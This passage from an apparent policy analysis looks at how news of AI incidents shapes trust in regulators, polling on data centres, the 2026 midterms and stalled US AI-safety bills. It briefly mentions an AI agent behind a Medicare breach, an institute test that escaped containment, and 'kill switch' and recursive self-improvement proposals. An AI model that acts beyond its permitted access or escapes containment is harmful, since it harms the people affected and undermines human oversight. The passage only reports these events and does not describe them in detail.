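Critics can fairly say that a body responsible for AI security should be able to contain its own experiments. The institute's defenders can reply that the test revealed behaviour the public needs to know about, and that it is better to find it in a test than after release. The incident raises doubts about the institute's competence, but it also gives people more reason to want somebody to do its job. The institute may also have gained some credibility by publishing its own account, as companies do when they disclose a crisis before others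 report it.

In an AI Policy Institute poll a month before the incident, 59% of American voters supported government testing and 23% opposed it. The question mentioned the objections that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and could slow American AI development, but not that a test might go wrong. Pollsters could add that objection for half of a new sample and see whether support falls. The results would still be a poor guide to British opinion, and a British poll would also have to ask whether people had heard of the institute.

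### The charge that labs write their own rules

Accusations of regulatory capture, such as David Sacks's against Anthropic, implicate the regulator as well as the company, because they suggest that the regulator's decisions reflect what the company wants. This is true whether critics object to strict rules, as Sacks does, or fear that labs will use their influence to obtain weak ones, as others do.

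Polls suggest many people are receptive to this charge. In Verasight's July survey, far more people thought industry-drafted rules mainly benefit companies than thought they mainly protect the public. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory government review of new models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. But neither poll asked whether people thought regulators were already captured, or whether they had seen news stories about it.

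Regulators can't avoid suspicion of being too close to the labs by keeping away from them, because they need access to unreleased models and help from people who understand them. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government set up a task force too. A reporter could present this as a company making amends or helping to investigate itself. Readers could judge better if the reporter explained who appoints the members, who pays them, and whether officials can publish findings the company dislikes.

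### Who appears to have authority in a dispute

Coverage of a dispute between a government and a lab also affects which of them seems entitled to decide. When Albanese criticised Sam Altman, the story presented an elected leader holding a foreign company to account. Emphasising the government's demand for answers strengthens its claim to authority. But ABC News also reported that officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them. Stories that emphasise the briefing make the government look dependent on the lab, because only the company could supply the answers the government had the right to demand.

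The labs sometimes ask governments to regulate AI. The day before Albanese spoke to the press, Altman and other heads of AI companies made this appeal to the United Nations. Such appeals support the idea that public bodies have the right to set limits, but they also imply that those bodies have so far failed to do so. They may also make the executives look more responsible than the officials they address.

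American voters are almost evenly divided on whether big technology companies or big government is the greater threat to the country's future. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% named technology companies and 47% named government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. Coverage that portrays a company as arrogant or the government as overbearing will therefore match what about half of voters already believe. In specific disputes, party can matter more than this general view, as it did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands.

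### Comparisons between countries

If news strongly influences trust in regulators, that trust should differ between countries with different media in ways that their politics and wealth can't explain. The closest evidence is about opinions of AI rather than of regulators. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Among those who gave an opinion, 65% thought AI was good for society, with results ranging from 43% in France to 85% in India.

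Rice and Wu measured trust by averaging how much people said they trusted the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders on a four-point scale. After adjusting for age, education, country and other factors, people one point higher on this scale were about 10 percentage points more likely to call AI good for society. Seeing science news one step more often, for example "sometimes" rather than "rarely", was associated with an increase of less than 2 percentage points. When Rice and Wu analysed each economy separately, trust was a significant predictor in 17 of the 20, and how often people saw science news was significant in only three.

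The effect of news may be larger than this suggests, because news can also influence trust in institutions, which the analysis holds constant. The survey also covered science news in general and did not record what that news said about AI. Differences between economies explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in opinion. Rice and Wu did not measure media systems, so even that share could come from culture, income or government rather than the press.

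Opinions of AI are a poor substitute for opinions of regulators. In Rice and Wu's data, 78% of Japanese respondents thought AI was good for society, compared with 54% in Britain. Yet KPMG found nearly the same confidence in government regulation in both countries, at 47% and 45%. China's 86% confidence might reflect state control of the news, satisfaction with the government, or reluctance to criticise it to a pollster, and a single survey can't separate these.

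A better comparison would use one incident and several countries. The Medicare breach, for example, was domestic news in Australia and foreign news in New Zealand. If pollsters had asked about trust in each country's own AI officials before and after September 2026, a fall only in Australia would suggest that the breach or its coverage caused it.

### Measuring trust in a named regulator

The Fox and Pew questions are useful because pollsters have repeated them, but they refer to "the federal government" and "the U.S. government". The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in spring and summer 2026 whether the government had done too little, which measures how much regulation people want rather than whom they trust. None of these questions can show how a story about one testing institute affects its reputation.

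A suitable poll would name the regulator and ask the same questions at least every few months, starting before any major incident. It would first ask whether people had heard of the regulator. It would then ask separate questions about whether the regulator is competent, honest and independent of the labs, and whether it should have the power to block a model's release. The last question measures legitimacy rather than trust.

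Low awareness would make such a poll expensive. If only 300 of 1,000 respondents knew enough about the regulator to give an opinion, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about eight points between two polls. Pollsters would need around 3,300 respondents per poll to reduce this to about four points, the usual figure when all 1,000 respondents give an opinion. Pollsters in Australia have a rare chance to take a first reading before the new regulator opens, because the government plans to introduce the AI safety legislation in 2027.

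## Whether changed opinion changes votes and laws

Before September 2026, many more American voters feared AI than voted with it in mind. Only 6% named it among their top two issues in The Argument's poll of May and June. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain expects opinion to move quickly if the danger becomes real, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

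The closest measures from after Coxon's resignation come from other pollsters. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling company TrueDot, dated 29 October, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, placing them 14th of 15 issues. This isn't directly comparable with the June figure, which was about twice as high, because TrueDot asked about one top issue rather than two, and about data centres rather than AI.

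### What the election surveys measured

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares the surveys around the congressional elections of 3 November in the most detail. The figures for the AP Voter Poll's top issues come from PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP Voter Poll | Most important issue facing the country | Economy about 40%, state of democracy about 30% |
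| AP Voter Poll | Importance of AI data centres | About 25% "crucial" |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| CBS exit poll | A data centre in the voter's community | 76% opposed |
| TrueDot | What Washington should prioritise in 2027 | Economy 38%, grocery costs 27%, data centres 10% |

None of these questions measures fear of extinction separately. NBC's question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence could give the same answer. A question that asks people to choose the most important issue from a list can't show how many would choose AI unless AI is on the list.

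NBC's two figures add up to 56%, which commentators used to argue that AI had been a leading issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said a majority had called data centres "a top issue". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite the figure when they describe AI as one of the most important issues facing the new Senate. But voters in the same exit poll could call as many issues important as they liked, and many more did so for corruption in government (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%).

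TrueDot also tested how much the wording of a question affects the answers. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked a follow-up question only if they said yes. Of that half, 33% reported an influence. Sampling error for groups of this size is about four points, so most of the 24-point gap must come from the wording.

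OpenAI, which would benefit from a finding that voters care little about data centres, paid for the survey. But the first version's result almost matches NBC's 56%, so TrueDot's sample was probably not unusual. NBC's figure would probably have been much lower too if voters had first been able to say that the subject made no difference to them.

### How data centres became a political issue

The share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to half by October, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). Candidates who supported data centres had a slight advantage at the start of the year but were at a disadvantage by the end.

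| Date in 2026 | Pollster and location asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| January | Politico, within three miles of home | 28% |
| Published 13 May | Gallup, local area | 70%, including 48% strongly |
| 28–31 August | Economist/YouGov, own community | Nearly two-thirds |
| Published 24 October | CNBC, nearby | 63% |
| October | Politico, within three miles of home | 50% |
| 3 November | NBC and CBS exit polls, own community | 76% |

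The Gallup figure is from Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), the Economist/YouGov figure from YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), and the CNBC figure from Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Only the two Politico results show a trend, since the others differ in wording and the exit polls covered only people who voted. But the table does show that large majorities opposed local data centres months before Coxon's post, so the post can't have started the backlash.

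News may still have contributed by informing people about the resources data centres use. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist in Pennsylvania, told Politico that data centres sound fine to people at first because of the jobs, but that people turn against them as they learn about the water and electricity involved. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats driving much of the increase.

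People can oppose a local data centre without opposing AI. In CNBC's poll, 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet more of them opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home (40%) than supported one (29%). Stockton University found a similar pattern in New Jersey, where voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town.

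### A local grievance and a distant catastrophe

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. About 80% voted to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

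Lundry found that the side favouring restrictions did best when the measure was concrete. It averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres at all and 79% in votes on a particular project, but only 51% on procedural rules that did not mention data centres, such as requiring a public vote on large developments. Lundry's explanation is that a data centre is the one part of the squeeze on household budgets that people can see and vote against, whereas they cannot vote on grocery prices.

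Extinction risk has almost none of these advantages as a cause of political action. It isn't tied to a building site that a town council could refuse to approve, and addressing it probably requires Congress and foreign governments to act. A pause in AI development would also delay products that people might want, whereas those who block a local data centre can go on using chatbots that run elsewhere.

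However, the local results overstate the difference, because voters have had few chances to vote directly on extinction risk. Voting against a data centre takes no extra effort once someone is in the voting booth, so a landslide shows which side voters are on, and signature collection is better evidence of how much they care. Most people in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, so a ballot measure for a pause might also win easily even though few voters treat the issue as a priority.

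Safety advocates could try to recruit opponents of data centres, but the two groups want different things. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. A developer that paid for its own power supply would address the most common complaint without making any model safer. In a TrueDot result more relevant to legitimacy, more voters said politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote (28%) than said the data centres themselves had (23%).

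### Whether data centres decided any elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the midterms. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after campaigning for tough policies on data centres, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes. The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) credits the issue with part of the victory.

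The Ohio Senate race is the most promising case of opinion on data centres changing votes. Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. CBS News (2026) reports that voters who opposed a data centre in their community favoured Brown. But nationally, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed one, so opponents would have leaned towards the Democrat even if the issue had changed no votes.

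Democrats also won in places such as Kansas and Mississippi, where they had not won Senate races for decades. In an election like that, candidates who attacked data centres would probably have done well anyway. Researchers could test whether the attacks helped by comparing the swing to Democrats in counties with a proposed data centre to the swing in similar counties of the same state without one. If the swing was the same in both, the issue probably changed few votes, though statewide advertising could have affected both groups.

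### What Congress did after the resignation

The main bill that senators discussed after Coxon's resignation built on earlier legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had steered that legislation through a committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was also working on the bill.

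Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go.

Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, sets out the provisions under discussion in mid-September:

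- The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a "duty of care".
- The secretary could send government auditors to test companies' products.
- The government could try to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

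Some coverage credited Coxon with these talks. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) said the post had done what a decade of hearings had not, and called Cruz a co-sponsor of the new legislation. But three days later, the senators still had not released the legislation's text.

Republican leaders did not want a law. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police". On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

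Some supporters of regulation also objected to parts of the leading proposals. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups called for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They also asked Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws, which the Senate draft would have restricted. A House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would also limit states, by blocking their laws on AI development for three years.

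The table separates what politicians said from what they put into a bill and what became law.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Statements and plans | Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell"; Bernie Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence |
| Draft under negotiation | The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill |
| Bills with a published sponsor and purpose | Obernolte and Trahan: large developers publish safety frameworks. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal: the Energy Department tests advanced AI. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran: powerful models have a "kill switch" |
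| Federal law | None from these proposals by early December 2026 |

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal used the resignation to demand a vote on their bill. Republican senator John Kennedy also planned to introduce a kill-switch bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect any of these proposals to advance. The resignation therefore gave sponsors a reason to promote their bills but did not win them enough votes to pass.

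The rules that did change were mostly local and about buildings. Ten of the 47 measures on data centres were only advisory. Others banned large facilities, paused construction or cancelled a project, but none of the 47 limits what an AI model may do.

### What the election changed

The election improved the prospects for a federal AI law, though few people seem to have voted for that reason. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, named AI safety as one of three priorities for the new Democratic majority, alongside affordability and accountability (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He proposed a Senate committee devoted to AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

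AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, responded to Hickenlooper with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and create a joint congressional committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes the wider debate among Senate Democrats over how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

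Democrats will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the House and, if every senator votes, 67 senators, so Democrats would have to change Trump's mind or win over at least 11 Republican senators.

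Congress can investigate without the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations Democrats have announced, whose subjects include AI companies, data centres and the chipmaker Nvidia. Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027, so hearings will probably come before any law. The hearings would also produce more news about AI, this time with politicians as the source of the coverage rather than its audience.

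### The British response

In Britain, the former minister and the Labour MP who quickly called for a superintelligence treaty and a ban on "out-of-control" models could not change the law alone. The government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so an individual MP's proposal rarely passes without ministers' support.

More than a hundred parliamentarians have signed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI, which suggests that campaigners can gain political support without first changing public opinion. But signing a statement carries little risk for a politician, and it does not show how they would vote on a bill that might lead an AI lab to leave London.

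### Paid political campaigns

Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate raised large sums for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later donated $1 million.

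These figures are contributions, not each side's total spending, and neither measures influence. Donors often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, so a group can back many winners without changing any results. Advertisements from the two sides may also cancel each other out. Ads that attack a candidate over an unrelated subject could affect who wins without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

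Brown's advertisements are a rare example of campaign ads mainly about AI infrastructure. Brown won, but no experiment has measured how many votes the ads gained. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing similar communities on either side of a television market boundary, since people on one side would have seen many more of the ads. Campaigns could also randomly choose which areas get an ad first, then survey voters in both groups of areas.

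Money can influence politicians without persuading voters. A legislator who sees a well-funded group attack a colleague over an issue may stay away from that issue for fear of being attacked too. This effect is hard to measure because it would consist of bills that nobody introduces.

Interest groups also pay for polls, and the two best-known examples from this election produced results that suited their sponsors. OpenAI's survey found that few voters put data centres first. Climate Power, an advocacy group, published an exit poll by Hart Research in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The results are compatible, since voters can prefer one party on an issue that does not decide their vote. A politician who saw only one of the polls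 could easily misjudge how much the issue matters.

### Politicians who react to the news itself

Media coverage can affect laws by changing what voters think, if politicians then respond to the voters. Politicians may also respond to the coverage itself, whether or not it has changed public opinion.

The timing in September suggests that the second route came first. Cruz made his remark within about two days of Coxon's post, and Gold reported the bill's momentum on 10 September. Interviews for the first widely reported poll began on 13 September, so the senators could not have been responding to polls about the resignation, although older polls already showed wide support for regulation.

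They may have been anticipating public opinion instead. A senator who sees a warning with 100 million views might expect voters to ask about it and want an answer ready. Party strategists think this way about data centres. In an August memo, the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns reportedly called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Jain's comparison with abortion gives politicians a reason to plan ahead, because polls taken before Roe v. Wade was overturned did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans.

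A politician may also find a warning convincing, or use it to promote a bill written earlier. All these motives can produce the same public statement, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

| Evidence | If public opinion moves politicians | If coverage moves politicians directly |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Polls or letters from constituents change first | Statements and bills come before any change in polls |
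| Differences between districts | Politicians act most where voters' worry has risen most | Action depends more on committee work and contact with experts or journalists |
| After coverage fades | Politicians continue if voters are still worried | Politicians lose interest even if voters are still worried |
| Private documents | Memos cite polls and messages from voters | Memos cite news stories, briefings and reporters' questions |

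An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could send some legislators' offices a summary of AI news, others a poll of their constituents, and a third group neither, then compare how many legislators in each group speak about AI or sponsor bills on it. The study would need many offices, so state legislatures, which have thousands of members in total, would suit it better than Congress.

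The data-centre backlash looks more like the first route. Opposition was widespread by the spring, residents organised petitions, and candidates then changed their positions. In the response to Coxon, senators spoke before pollsters had measured any change, and the bill stalled within three weeks. Public pressure may partly explain the difference, but a town council can also block a building without the agreement of Congress or the president.
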